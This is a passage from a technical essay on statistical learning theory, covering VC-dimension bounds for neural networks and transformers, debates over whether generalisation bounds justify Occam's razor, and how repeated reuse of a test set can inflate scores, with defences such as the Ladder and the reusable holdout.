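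A more careful construction puts most of the probability on a single input, so that the others seldom turn up. It shows that a learner who needs a true error of at most ε on every distribution must have at least about

(d − 1) / 32ε

examples. Skalse (2023), in *VC Theory Overview*, describes the upper and lower bounds as nearly equal. They are nearly equal in how they grow, since both are proportional to d/ε apart from a logarithm, but the constants are far apart. For d = 101 and a true error of 1%, the lower bound asks for about 310 examples, and the zero-error form of the VC bound asks for about 282,000. The number that a learner really needs in the worst case lies somewhere in that range.

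If d is infinite, the coin-flip argument works for every sample size, so no number of examples is enough. If d is finite, the VC bound gives a number that is enough for every distribution. A finite VC dimension is therefore necessary and sufficient for learning over all distributions. According to one of Srebro's slides, the question comes from Valiant at Harvard in 1984 and the answer from Moscow in 1971. The answer does not cover Valiant's limit on computing time, and Skalse points out that finding a system that fits the examples is computationally intractable for some classes of finite dimension.

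### Classes with no fixed size

A designer often doesn't know how rich a class a problem needs. A small class may contain no good system, and the union of all the classes being considered may have an infinite VC dimension.

*Structural risk minimisation* deals with this by dividing δ among classes, just as the description-length bound with unequal weights divides it among systems. The designer lists the classes in advance, such as decision trees of depth 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with a finite VC dimension. *Nonuniform Learning* (Sutherland, 2024) suggests giving class j a weight of 6/(π²j²). These weights sum to 1 because the sum of 1/j² over all positive whole numbers is π²/6. The method chooses the system with the smallest sum of observed error and margin, using the margin for the smallest class that contains the system.

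Not knowing the right class widens the margin only slightly. Suppose class j consists of the linear rules on the first j inputs in a fixed list. A rule from class 100 has a weight of about 1 in 16,000, which adds 9.7 to a numerator of 871 and increases the margin for 100,000 examples from 26.4 to 26.5 percentage points. If every class contains just one system, the method reduces to the description-length bound with unequal weights.

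This construction resolves a puzzle at the end of Srebro's slides. The class of all computable functions has infinite VC dimension, so no single sample size is enough to learn every function in it. Yet the description-length bound covers every program in a language, and a learner who picks the shortest program that fits the data will succeed given enough examples. Both are true because the number of examples needed depends on the length of the best program. Sutherland calls this weaker form of learning nonuniform, and proves that a class of two-output systems can be learned this way exactly when it is a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension. The designer can't know in advance how many examples to collect, but can compute a valid bound for whatever system the learner produces.

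Sutherland also warns against taking the minimisation too literally. The margins hold for every distribution and are usually too large, so minimising them favours small classes too strongly and gives results that depend on how good the theorist's inequalities are. Most practitioners try several classes and choose between them using held-out data.

### Bits and dimension compared

Descriptions of k bits specify at most 2^k systems, and shattering d inputs takes at least 2^d systems, so d is at most k. The VC dimension therefore never exceeds the description length, and it can be much smaller. Even so, the VC bound is often looser in practice than the description-length bound.

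Take the linear rule with 101 weights again, counting the constant, and 100,000 examples at 95% confidence. The VC margin is

√( 8 × (101 × ln(2e × 100,000/101) + ln 40) / 100,000 ) = √( 8 × 871.4 / 100,000 ) ≈ 26.4 points

If the designer stores each weight in 8 bits, the rule has a description of 808 bits, and the description-length margin is

√( (808 × 0.693 + 3.0) / 200,000 ) = √( 563.1 / 200,000 ) ≈ 5.3 points

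The VC margin is five times as large, mostly because of the proof. Comparing two samples meant replacing ε with ε/2, which puts a factor of four under the square root. Each pair of examples can contribute anything from −1 to +1, twice the range of a single error, which puts another factor of four under the root. Together these make the margin four times as large. The remaining factor of 1.24 comes from the number of labellings, since 2^1,252 labellings correspond to 12.4 bits per weight instead of 8. With the constants of the description-length bound, 12.4 bits per weight would give a margin of 6.6 points. Srebro quotes a sharper theorem, without specifying its constant, in which the margin is proportional to √((d + ln(1/δ))/m) and has no logarithm of m.

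The VC bound holds for every rule with real-valued weights, while the 5.3-point bound applies only to rules whose weights fit into 8 bits. Any extra errors that rounding to 8 bits causes on the sample count toward the observed error, so rounding can help only if it adds few errors.

The VC bound is tighter than the description-length bound when the precision is high and the VC dimension is low. An interval with two 64-bit endpoints takes 128 bits to describe. If it makes no errors on 3,000 examples, the description-length bound on its true error is 3.1%. The VC bound is 2.0%, regardless of the endpoints' precision.

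Moran and Yehudayoff proved that a finite VC dimension d also guarantees a sample compression bound, although the number of examples their scheme keeps may grow exponentially with d.

### Weights and layers

The VC dimension d can be calculated exactly for only a few classes. Shalizi describes a method by Vapnik, Levin and LeCun that estimates d by fitting the class to simulated data and measuring how much the fit varies from run to run. Shalizi, McDonald and Schervish worked out how much extra margin is needed to account for the error in such an estimate. For neural networks, theorists have mostly relied on formulas based on the number of weights, W, and the number of layers, L.

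The answer depends on what each unit in the network does with its weighted sum. If a unit outputs only 0 or 1 according to whether the sum passes a threshold, then d grows in proportion to W log W, whatever the depth. Most modern networks use units whose output varies continuously, such as the ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights in L layers satisfies

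c · W · L · log(W/L) ≤ d ≤ C · W · L · log W

for some constants c and C. With ReLU units, d can therefore be far larger than the number of weights.

The upper bound comes from counting regions in the space of all weight settings. Fix m inputs and, for each one, which units are on. The network's output is then a polynomial in the weights. A result of Hugh Warren's limits how many combinations of signs a set of polynomials can take, and applying it layer by layer limits the number of labellings. The lower bound uses the same trick as the sine family. The network stores many labels in the binary digits of a single weight, selects that weight according to one part of the input, and uses its remaining layers to extract the digit that another part specifies. Deeper networks can extract more digits per weight, about L · log(W/L). Bartlett and colleagues also proved that ReLU networks can't extract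 digits much more efficiently than this.

Their upper bound has explicit constants. A network that gives a yes-or-no answer about a 28-by-28-pixel colour image, using three hidden layers of 512 ReLU units each, has about 1.73 million weights. The formula allows it a VC dimension of up to 116 million. The square-root form of the VC bound needs about 230 examples per unit of dimension, which would be 27 billion images for this network, before its margin falls below 50 percentage points.

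Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also have attention steps, which give some parts of the input more weight than others. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, analyse a version in which each attention step uses only the highest-scoring positions. They prove an upper bound proportional to L · W · log(TW), where T is the length of the input, and a nearly matching lower bound. Longer inputs therefore raise the VC dimension, but only logarithmically. Real transformers use softmax attention, which uses exponentials to spread attention over all positions. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, show that the VC dimension of these transformers is still finite and, for a fixed architecture, grows at most with the fourth power of the input length. Their best lower bound grows only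 linearly, so the true rate is unknown.

Developers seldom publish the layer counts of their strongest models. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and 126 layers, accepts inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. With base-2 logarithms, L · W · log(TW) is about 2.8 quadrillion. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the constant is unknown and Llama uses softmax attention.

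Computers store weights with finite precision, which gives a lower limit on how large d can be: with 16 bits per weight, the class is finite and d is at most 6.5 trillion. If d were that large, there would be only 2.4 training tokens per unit of dimension. The VC bound would then be vacuous even if every token were an independent example, and tokens within a document are far from independent.

### Random labels

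Huge upper bounds left open the possibility that training never uses most of a network's capacity. Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues tested this in their 2016 paper *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained standard networks on the relabelled images without changing the training settings.

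A small version of Google's Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, and a network with three hidden layers of 512 units both reached 100% accuracy on the training set with random labels. Both got roughly 10% of the test images right, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, they also reached 100% on the training set, but got about 86% and 52% of the test images right, respectively. Random labels took only moderately longer to fit. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in a thousand categories, a larger Inception network fitted about 95% of the random training labels. The paper also proves that a two-layer ReLU network with 2m + n weights can produce any outputs on m inputs of n numbers each.

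Turning off the usual techniques for discouraging overfitting lowered the Inception network's test accuracy on true labels only from about 89% to 86%, so these techniques do not seem to be the main reason for its good results.

The experiment shows that a bound whose margin depends only on the class and the number of examples cannot explain why networks trained on true labels do well on new examples. Such a bound has the same margin for the network trained on true labels and the one trained on random labels. The second network has an observed error of zero and a true error of 90%, so the margin must be at least 90 percentage points. At best, the bound guarantees that the Inception network trained on true labels has a true error of at most 90%, while its measured error was about 14%. The researchers tried only a few random labellings and did not show that the networks could fit every one,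 but the argument requires only that the networks can fit a typical one.

None of this contradicts VC theory. Skalse stresses that the theorems apply to neural networks and describe the worst case correctly, since one can construct labels that a network can express but needs enormous amounts of data to learn. But the bounds must hold for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs, including functions that never arise in practice. Skalse would instead put a probability distribution over the functions to be learned and require success only with high probability under that distribution.

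### Restricting the class to what training finds

A natural repair is to shrink the class, since networks trained on true labels may all belong to a small subset of those the architecture can express, such as those with small weights. A bound for that subset could be much tighter. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued that even the best possible subset may not be enough. They first observed that several published bounds based on the size of the weights grew as the training set grew, although the networks' test error fell.

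Their theoretical argument starts with a simple linear classifier. Each input has a signal part, which reveals the correct label, and a noise part with far more coordinates than there are examples. Training adds up the examples, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1), so the classifier picks up the signal along with the noise of every training example. Random directions in a space with so many coordinates are almost perpendicular, so the stored noise hardly affects its predictions on new inputs, and the true error is close to zero.

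Now suppose we reverse the noise part of every training example and leave the signal and the label alone. If the signal contributes 4 to an example's score in favour of the correct label and the example's own noise contributes 32, the original example scores 36 and the reversed one scores 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original. Any collection of samples with a total probability above one half must therefore include some sample together with its reversed version.

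A *uniform* bound limits the gap between true and observed error for every system in a class at once. Even the smallest class one could hope for, containing only the classifiers that training produces on typical samples, must include one with a true error near zero and an observed error of 100% on another typical sample. The margin of a uniform bound is then nearly 100 percentage points, although every classifier in the class is good. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a wide ReLU network trained to tell two concentric spheres apart in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as they added data, but when they moved the training points onto the opposite sphere and relabelled them accordingly, the network got nearly all of them wrong.

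The classifier in this example looks bad on the reversed sample but is good. Someone who wants a guarantee is worried about the opposite mistake, trusting a bad classifier because it looks good on the sample. Nagarajan and Kolter's argument applies only to bounds that limit the gap in both directions, and two replies from 2020 use that restriction.

In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro studied linear regression with noisy data, where the rule with the smallest weights that fits the data exactly is known to approach the best possible error. They confirmed that no two-sided uniform bound can explain this, even for a class tailored to the algorithm and the distribution. A uniform bound did explain it when they considered only rules with zero error on the sample and weights below a certain size. The classifier that fails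 on the reversed sample would not count against such a bound, because its observed error on that sample is not zero. The zero-error forms of the description-length and VC bounds are also restricted to rules with zero observed error.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, by Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, instead compares the trained system with a surrogate, a second system that exists only in the proof and leaves out some of the accidental detail that training picked up. The surrogate may fit the sample slightly worse, but it belongs to a class with a small uniform margin. A separate argument limits how far its true error can differ from that of the trained system. The paper applies this method to an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's.

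Both replies prove their results for simplified problems with a known distribution, and neither yields a number that a verifier could compute for a large network from its training data. The bounds that give useful numbers for real networks depend on how many bits the trained weights take up after compression, so they don't treat all weight settings alike.

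## Do the bounds favour simple systems or only small classes?

Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The bounds seem to support it. If two systems with descriptions of 1,000 and 50,000 bits both get 100,000 examples right, the bounds on their true error are 0.7% and 29% respectively. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth named their 1987 theorem after the razor. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) quotes their claim that the razor produces hypotheses that "with high probability will be predictive of future observations".

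Critics of this claim accept the theorem. They deny that simplicity is what makes the proof work.

### A million lines in one bit

A program of a million lines, full of patches and special cases, has a text 320 million bits long at 40 characters a line. If that text is the description, the program must fit about 22 billion examples without error to get a 1% bound on its error rate.

Now suppose that, before anyone draws an example, the designer adapts the language that described the lookup table in one bit, so that the bit 1 means this program and every other description begins with a 0. If the program makes no errors on 3,000 examples, then at 95% confidence its true error is at most

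(1 × 0.693 + 3.0) / 3,000 ≈ 0.12%

The same figure is valid here, although the program is just as ugly. It was false for the lookup table because the designer wrote the language after seeing the examples.

The other systems' descriptions each grow by only one bit, which raises the bound for the 1,000-bit system from 0.696% to 0.697%. But the designer can't give every program a short codeword. By Kraft's inequality, at most two programs can have one-bit codewords, and at most 1,024 can have ten-bit codewords. The proof depends on this limit, and it holds whichever programs get the short codewords.

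### Long rules, but few of them

Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, makes the same objection with a class of deliberately complicated rules. He numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. With 3,000 examples there are 430 such primes. If one of these 430 rules makes no errors on the examples, the union bound puts its true error at no more than (ln 430 + 3.0)/3,000, or 0.30%. Yet if the rules are numbered from shorter programs to longer ones, the rule for m = 7 is about 2.3 million bits long and the rule for m = 11 about 987 billion.

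The objection doesn't depend on Shalizi's rules. A defender of simplicity could rightly say that those rules are simpler than they look, because "run program number 11^(11^11)" is itself a short description. But suppose someone picks 430 programs at random, each a million lines long, before anyone draws the examples. Almost none of them will have a short description in any language that existed before the choice, and the bound is still 0.30%.

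In 1978, nine years before the Occam theorem, Judea Pearl called the role of simplicity "only incidental to the analysis" in a passage that Sterkenburg quotes. Pearl's reason was that any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given identical results. More recently, Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* argued against the 1987 justification of Occam's razor by proving a parallel theorem for an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers as many rules as an Occam algorithm does but takes the most complex ones.

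*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, a reply to Herrmann by Zaman Keinath-Esmail and Ard Louis, objects that there may be no most complex rule, because descriptions can get longer without limit. It also says that starting with short descriptions has a practical advantage. A designer who doesn't know how complex the true rule is can allow longer and longer descriptions until one fits, and this search eventually reaches every rule in the language. A fixed list of 430 rules, by contrast, may contain none that fits. But Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree that the theorem gives no reason to think simpler rules more credible, and they concede that other orderings of the rules could serve the same purpose.

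### Sterkenburg's case for simple classes

Sterkenburg also gives up on measuring the simplicity of individual systems, because any rule that is short in one language is long in some other language. The VC dimension is a property of a class and does not depend on the language used to describe the class's members. He therefore treats it as a robust measure of simplicity, by which a class is simple if it can fit few patterns of labels.

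VC dimension can disagree with a count of parameters. The sine family, for example, has one parameter but infinite VC dimension. Vapnik took Occam's razor to be a preference for few parameters, found no support for that in the theory, and suggested discarding the principle. Sterkenburg keeps the principle and counts the sine family as extremely complex.

He calls his argument "means-ends" because it recommends a means to people who already have a certain end. It assumes that the problem fits the theory, with independent draws and a true error that the designer wants to minimise. It also assumes that the designer wants a method that, given enough examples, will probably find nearly the best system in the class, whatever the distribution. Such a method exists only if the VC dimension is finite, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee. Designers should therefore choose the simplest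 class that their knowledge of the problem allows.

The step about VC dimension is a theorem, so any weakness must be in another step. The advice needs the phrase "that their knowledge of the problem allows", because otherwise the best choice would be a class containing a single system, which has VC dimension 0 and leaves nothing to learn. But the phrase also makes the advice useful only to designers who know enough to rule out most systems in advance. Sterkenburg's 2025 sequel acknowledges the worry that this no longer describes deep learning, where designers choose rich, generic architectures.

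Zhao (2018), in *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction*, raises a different difficulty. A designer must know that the VC dimension is finite, but no general procedure can decide this for every class that a formula of arithmetic can define. This matters less in practice because, as Zhao grants, we can usually tell whether the dimension is finite for a particular class, and the verifier needs only an upper limit on it, such as the one for ReLU networks.

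The sequel extends the argument to structural risk minimisation, which lets a designer use many classes at once. It also answers a charge of circularity. The philosopher John Norton holds that appeals to simplicity stand in for facts about the domain, so a preference for simple classes would help only where those facts favour them. Sterkenburg replies that the preference is a good bet even for someone who doubts that the facts favour simple classes.

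Suppose 100 nested classes have VC dimensions from 1 to 100. A designer who treats them all as one class gets a margin proportional to √(100 + ln(1/δ)). If the designer divides δ equally among the classes instead, the margin for a system from class n is proportional to

√(n + ln 100 + ln(1/δ))

At 95% confidence, dividing δ makes the margin 44% smaller for a system from class 25 and 2% larger for one from class 100. Only systems from the last five classes get a worse guarantee.

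This is a good reason to divide δ, but the bet works for small classes of any kind. A class containing only the million-line program has VC dimension 0, so no class is simpler by Sterkenburg's measure. He and Shalizi agree on the mathematics and disagree mainly about whether "simple" is a good word for a class that can fit few patterns. Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni, who brought the theory to philosophers' attention, preferred to avoid the word and wrote that the method trades fit against "something else".

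### Classes that the data could have refuted

Karl Popper held that a theory's merit lies in what it rules out, and he equated simplicity with falsifiability. The VC dimension makes this idea precise. If a class has VC dimension d, then for any d + 1 inputs there is a labelling that none of its systems can produce, so d + 1 examples can be enough to refute the whole class. David Corfield, Bernhard Schölkopf and Vapnik argued in 2009 that this measures falsifiability better than Popper's own proposal, which Popper believed agreed with the number of free parameters. By that count the sine family should be easy to refute, but there are sets of inputs of every size on which it can fit any labels.

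Balduzzi (2011), in *Falsification and future performance*, counts the refuted possibilities directly. On 3,000 emails, the threshold filters can fit 3,001 labellings, or 11.6 bits, and rule out the other 2,988.4 bits. Balduzzi restates a version of the VC bound in these terms. If the class rules out F bits on m examples, the margin is about

2.04 · √(1 − F/m) + 0.83 · √((1 + log₂(1/δ))/m)

For the spam filters, this gives a margin of 16 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a class that rules out no labellings, F is zero and the margin is over 200 points. Balduzzi prefers this count to the VC dimension because it depends on the labellings that the class excludes on the actual inputs, whereas the VC dimension only limits how many labellings the class can produce on the worst possible inputs.

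According to Balduzzi, Popper never explained why we should trust the predictions of a theory that has survived severe tests, and the bound helps to fill that gap. But it does so only if cases are drawn independently from one distribution, which already makes future cases resemble past ones. Sterkenburg's sequel notes that this is a kind of assumption that nature is uniform. The bound doesn't give anyone who doubts that assumption a reason to accept it.

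### No free lunch

A class can be small and highly falsifiable without containing a single good system. The *no-free-lunch theorems* show that mathematics can't guarantee a good system without assumptions about the problem. As in the earlier coin-flip argument, every method gets half of the unseen inputs wrong when averaged over all possible labellings, including choosing the simplest rule that fits. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos concluded that for every domain where the simpler of two rules is more accurate, there is another where the more complex one is.

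The bounds are consistent with this because they do not guarantee a low observed error. If we test 430 unrelated rules on 3,000 coin-flip labels, the best rule will get about 47% wrong. The square-root form adds 3.9 points, for a bound of about 51%. The true error is 50%, so the bound holds even though the search found no good rule, and the high observed error shows that the search failed.

Sterkenburg divides the chosen system's true error into the error of the best system in the class and the extra error from having to choose using a sample. A low VC dimension limits only the extra error. Removing systems from a class can never lower the error of its best member and may raise it a great deal.

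Whether simple classes tend to contain good systems depends on the world. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* observes that data from practical problems are often structured enough to compress, and cites work by Mingard and colleagues on deep networks' bias toward functions with short descriptions. These observations may help explain why preferring simplicity often succeeds, but they don't guarantee that it will succeed on the next problem.

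### Accuracy and truth

Arguments about the razor often run three claims together:

1. The observed error is close to the true error.
2. The true error is low.
3. The simplest system that fits the examples is the true one.

The bounds support the claim that the true error is close to the observed error, or at least not much higher, when the draws are independent and the designer chose the class or language in advance. But the probability describes the draw before it happens. Sterkenburg points out in the sequel that applying the result to one particular system requires a further step, such as Ronald Fisher's argument that either the two errors are close or something exceptional has occurred.

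The bounds guarantee a low true error only if the observed error is also low. The million-line program has a bound of 0.12% because it made no mistakes on 3,000 examples. If it had made 1,500, the bound would have been slightly above 50%, even with the same one-bit codeword.

The bounds do not show that the simplest system is true. Two spam filters can both classify 3,000 emails perfectly and disagree about a rare kind of email that the sample did not include. The bound applies to both, though at most one of them is always right. Shalizi adds that a model known to be false can predict better than the correct one if fitting the correct one would take far more data than anyone has. The philosopher Kevin Kelly objects that we use beliefs to guide actions, and actions can change the distribution that the examples came from. For example, a rule that predicts rain from a falling barometer may have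 a low error, but pushing the needle up will not prevent rain.

### What an assessor can give credit for

An assessor should therefore give credit for what the designer committed to before anyone drew the examples, whether that was a single program, a list of candidates, a language or a sequence of classes. A short program in a language chosen beforehand gets a tighter bound, even if the designer wrote the program after studying the data. Elegance noticed only afterwards does not tighten the bound further. Sterkenburg's sequel makes the same point about someone who fits a high-degree polynomial perfectly to a sample and then defines a class containing only that polynomial.

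An assessor can credit a system's elegance only by counting every system that might have seemed elegant if the data had come out differently. If there were a billion such systems, one that made no errors on 3,000 examples would have an error bound of 0.79%. That bound is respectably low, but nobody can reliably list those systems after seeing which one was chosen.

An assessor needs evidence that the designer chose the language before the draw, such as a copy deposited beforehand, because inspecting the language isn't enough. Wolpert (1990), in *The Relationship Between Occam's Razor and Convergent Guessing*, saw that hiding the data in the method of interpreting descriptions would make simplicity scores meaningless, so he required that the method be able to reproduce any finite sample exactly. But the language that gave the lookup table a one-bit codeword can meet this requirement, because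 its ordinary descriptions still cover every other sample.

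## What repeated testing on the same examples gives away

A team practices *adaptive reuse* when it redesigns its system after seeing a test score, then tests it again on the same examples. A list of candidates deposited before the examples were drawn doesn't cover the final system, because the team designed that system after seeing how earlier versions scored.

### Designs fixed in advance and designs that follow the scores

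Suppose t designs exist before anyone draws the m test examples. Picking one of them takes log₂ t bits, so the description-length bound gives every design on the list a margin of

√( (ln t + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

With 10,000 examples at 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points for one design, 2.2 points for 1,000 designs and 2.9 points for a million. For t designs and m examples, the margin is of order √(log t / m), so it grows slowly as the list of designs gets longer.

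The guarantee is much weaker when each design can depend on the scores of earlier ones. After t tests on the same m examples, the gap between a design's test score and its true accuracy can be of order √(t/m), so four times as many tests can double it (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019, *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*).

### A good score from random guesses

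*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to raise a system's score on the test examples above its accuracy on new ones without knowing anything about the problem. For example, given 10,000 test examples with two equally common labels, an attacker can submit 1,000 systems that each assign labels at random, keep those that score above 50%, and build a final system that gives each input the label that most of the kept systems give it.

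Each random system's score varies around 50% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. About 500 of them score above 50%, averaging 50.4%, and the final system takes a majority vote of these. On any one test example, the correct label gets an average of about 252 votes, with a standard deviation of about 11, so the majority is correct on about 57% of the test examples. On new inputs the votes are still random, so the true accuracy is 50%. A tester who treated the final system as if it had been designed without using the test scores would claim, at 95% confidence, a true accuracy of at least 56%.

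The best of the 1,000 random systems would typically score only 51.6%, so most of the gain comes from the final step, the only one that uses earlier scores. When t is much smaller than m, the gain is about 0.22 · √(t/m). The attacker can raise the score to about 60% by reversing the labels of the 500 discarded systems and letting them vote too. Weighting each vote by its system's score, as Feldman and colleagues do, raises it to about 62%.

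An honest team can do something similar by accident. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) note in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that the strategy resembles the common practice of selecting and combining some of the models one has tried.

### Counting what the designer saw

The description-length bound still works here if we count the bits in the *transcript*, the list of answers the designer received from the test set, instead of the bits in the system. Suppose the transcript is b bits long and the designer learns about the test examples in no other way. We can treat the designer, including any training data, habits and hunches, as a fixed rule that turns each transcript into a design. There are at most 2^b transcripts, so the rule can produce at most 2^b designs, and the margin for a fixed list applies with t = 2^b even if nobody knows the rule.

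Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove this in a general form. If each analysis goes wrong on a fresh sample with probability at most β, then an analysis chosen using b bits of information about the sample goes wrong on that sample with probability at most 2^b · β. The bits from successive steps add up. If the designer makes some decisions by tossing coins, the argument holds for each outcome of the tosses.

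The table shows the margin for the design that a team produces after 1,000 tests on the same 10,000 examples, at 95% confidence.

| What the team learns | Bits in the transcript | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.2 |
| Which of 1,000 fixed designs is best | 10 | 2.2 |
| "Improved" or "not improved", with at most 20 improvements | 138 | 7.0 |
| Whether each score is above 50% | 1,000 | 18.7 |
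| Each score, to the nearest whole percent | 6,658 | 48 |
| Each exact score | 13,288 | 68 |

The attacker who reverses the discarded systems gains 10 points and needs to know only whether each score is above 50%. The 18.7-point margin for those yes-or-no answers is therefore less than twice what an attacker can achieve. The 68-point margin for exact scores looks much more pessimistic, since weighting the votes by exact scores gains only about 12 points.

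A team that revises its system forty times and tests each version on fresh examples needs 120,000 examples in total to guarantee an error rate of at most 0.1% each time. If the team instead runs all forty tests on the same examples and learns only "pass" or "fail" from each, the transcript has 40 bits. A single set of about 30,700 examples is then enough to give the same 0.1% bound for a final design that makes no errors on it.

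### Answers that reveal less

Rounding the scores shortens the transcript only a little, because the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the number of possible scores. In the example above, rounding to whole percentages halves it. Blum and Hardt also prove that the majority-vote attack still gains on the order of √(t/m) when the reported scores are off by up to 1/√m, which is one percentage point for 10,000 examples.

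A better method is to make most of the answers predictable. Suppose the tester says only "improved" or "not improved", and says "improved" only when a design beats the record by at least one percentage point. The tester also decides in advance to stop after 20 improvements, which is enough to bring the observed error from 20% down to zero. To write down the transcript, we only have to say which tests produced an improvement. If there were j improvements among t tests, there are C(t, j) possibilities, so with at most B improvements the number of transcripts is

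C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, B)

This is the same sum as in the Sauer–Shelah lemma, and for large t its logarithm is at most about B · log₂ t bits. With 1,000 tests and 20 improvements, the logarithm is 138 bits. A million tests with the same 20 improvements would take 338 bits and give a margin of 10.9 points, while a million unrestricted yes-or-no answers would give a vacuous bound. Dwork and colleagues use this count in their SparseValidate method, where the rare answer is that a result failed to hold up on the test set.

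Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* applies the idea to public leaderboards, where competitors also want to see a score. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the competitor's previous best by more than a fixed step η, and rounds that score to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Since errors lie between 0 and 1, there can be only about 1/η improvements. Recording when each one happened and what the new score was takes about log₂ t + log₂(1/η) bits, and their full count is

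b = (1/η + 2) · log₂(4t/η)

A small step makes the transcript long, and a large step makes the published score inaccurate. The two sources of error balance when the step η is of order (log(tm)/m)^(1/3), which is also the order of the total error. With 10,000 examples and a step of five points, the published best score is within about 16 points of the truth after 1,000 submissions and within about 19 points after a million. These worst-case errors are large, but they hardly grow with the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can have a worst-case error below the order of √(log t / m), so there is still a gap between the best known method and the theoretical limit.

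Other researchers showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can accurately score many more than m² adaptively chosen systems. The Ladder avoids this limit because it never reports how good an unsuccessful submission was. It is weaker when one competitor opens several accounts, because each account gets its own answers. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

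Blum and Hardt tried the majority-vote attack on 4,000 simulated labels. Under ordinary scoring, the attacker's published error fell far below 50%. They also adapted the attack to work better against a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. That version still kept the published error about as close to the true error as one would expect for the best of a fixed list of random systems.

The *reusable holdout* of Dwork and colleagues adds noise to test scores as well as revealing them rarely. The designer may do anything with the training set but can use the test set only through a program. For each system, the program compares the training score with the test score. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training score, which the designer already knew. If they differ by more, it returns the test score with random noise added. The program stops answering once it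 has returned a fixed number of these noisy scores.

The program adds noise to the threshold too, so no single test example affects any answer much. This property, *differential privacy*, also limits how far the designer can fit the test set. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of test examples, as long as the number of times the designer overfits grows more slowly than the square of the number of test examples.

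Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes unrelated to the label. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both the training and the test set, but 50% on fresh data. With the reusable holdout, the same procedure no longer overfitted to the test set. This is evidence that the method works, but the proof's guarantee doesn't cover it because the experiment used lower settings than the proof requires.

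### Popular benchmarks have held up

Most benchmarks take none of these precautions. Feldman and colleagues point out that researchers have published hundreds of results on the same 50,000 ImageNet test images, and that tuning has probably added thousands more tests. After 5,000 exact scores, the transcript margin for 50,000 examples is 74 percentage points, so a test score guarantees almost nothing about accuracy on new examples.

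In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked published results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by building new test sets, carefully following the original procedures. According to Mania and colleagues, accuracy generally fell on the new images, as it can whenever the data change, but there was little or no sign of overfitting from repeated testing. Models that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one. If repeated testing had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost their lead, since their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from. Yadav and Bottou built a new test set for MNIST's handwritten digits and also observed no overfitting.

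Competitions on the website Kaggle allow a comparison without any change in the data. Kaggle divides each hidden test set in two. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and the private part decides the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues studied such competitions on a large scale in 2019 and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025).

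Blum and Hardt analysed a Kaggle competition on predicting the quality of photographs, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. Kaggle scored the submissions on 3,600 public and 8,400 private examples. The top 50 did slightly worse on the public examples than on the private ones, which is the opposite of what overfitting would produce, and the difference was no larger than one would expect from a random split. When Blum and Hardt recomputed the rankings with the Ladder, only a few neighbouring places in the top ten changed.

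### Why the worst case did not happen

Part of the explanation is that models make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, a pair was both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If models with the same accuracies had erred independently, the figure would have been 62%. The union bound counts these shared failures many times.

An exact calculation for models fixed in advance, each with a true accuracy of 75.6%, shows that about 257,000 can be tested on 50,000 images before the chance that any score is off by more than one point exceeds 5%. The square-root form gives a limit of only about 550. Accounting for the measured similarity between models raises the exact limit fourfold. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity can also help when designs are adaptive, but only if all the designs the team might have produced are similar, and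 nobody can observe the ones it didn't produce.

The number of possible labels also matters, because a random guess at one of 1,000 labels is right on about one image in a thousand, so its score reveals little about the rest. Feldman and colleagues prove that the number of tests needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of labels, as long as the number of tests isn't too large. When they deliberately tried to overfit to ImageNet, their best attack started from a good model and chose only between that model's top guesses for each image, which makes the problem nearly a two-label one. With 5,000 tests it gained about 3 points, compared with 7 to 12 points for the random-guess attacks on two labels with the same ratio of tests to examples. They doubt that a well-intentioned researcher would carry out such an attack by accident.

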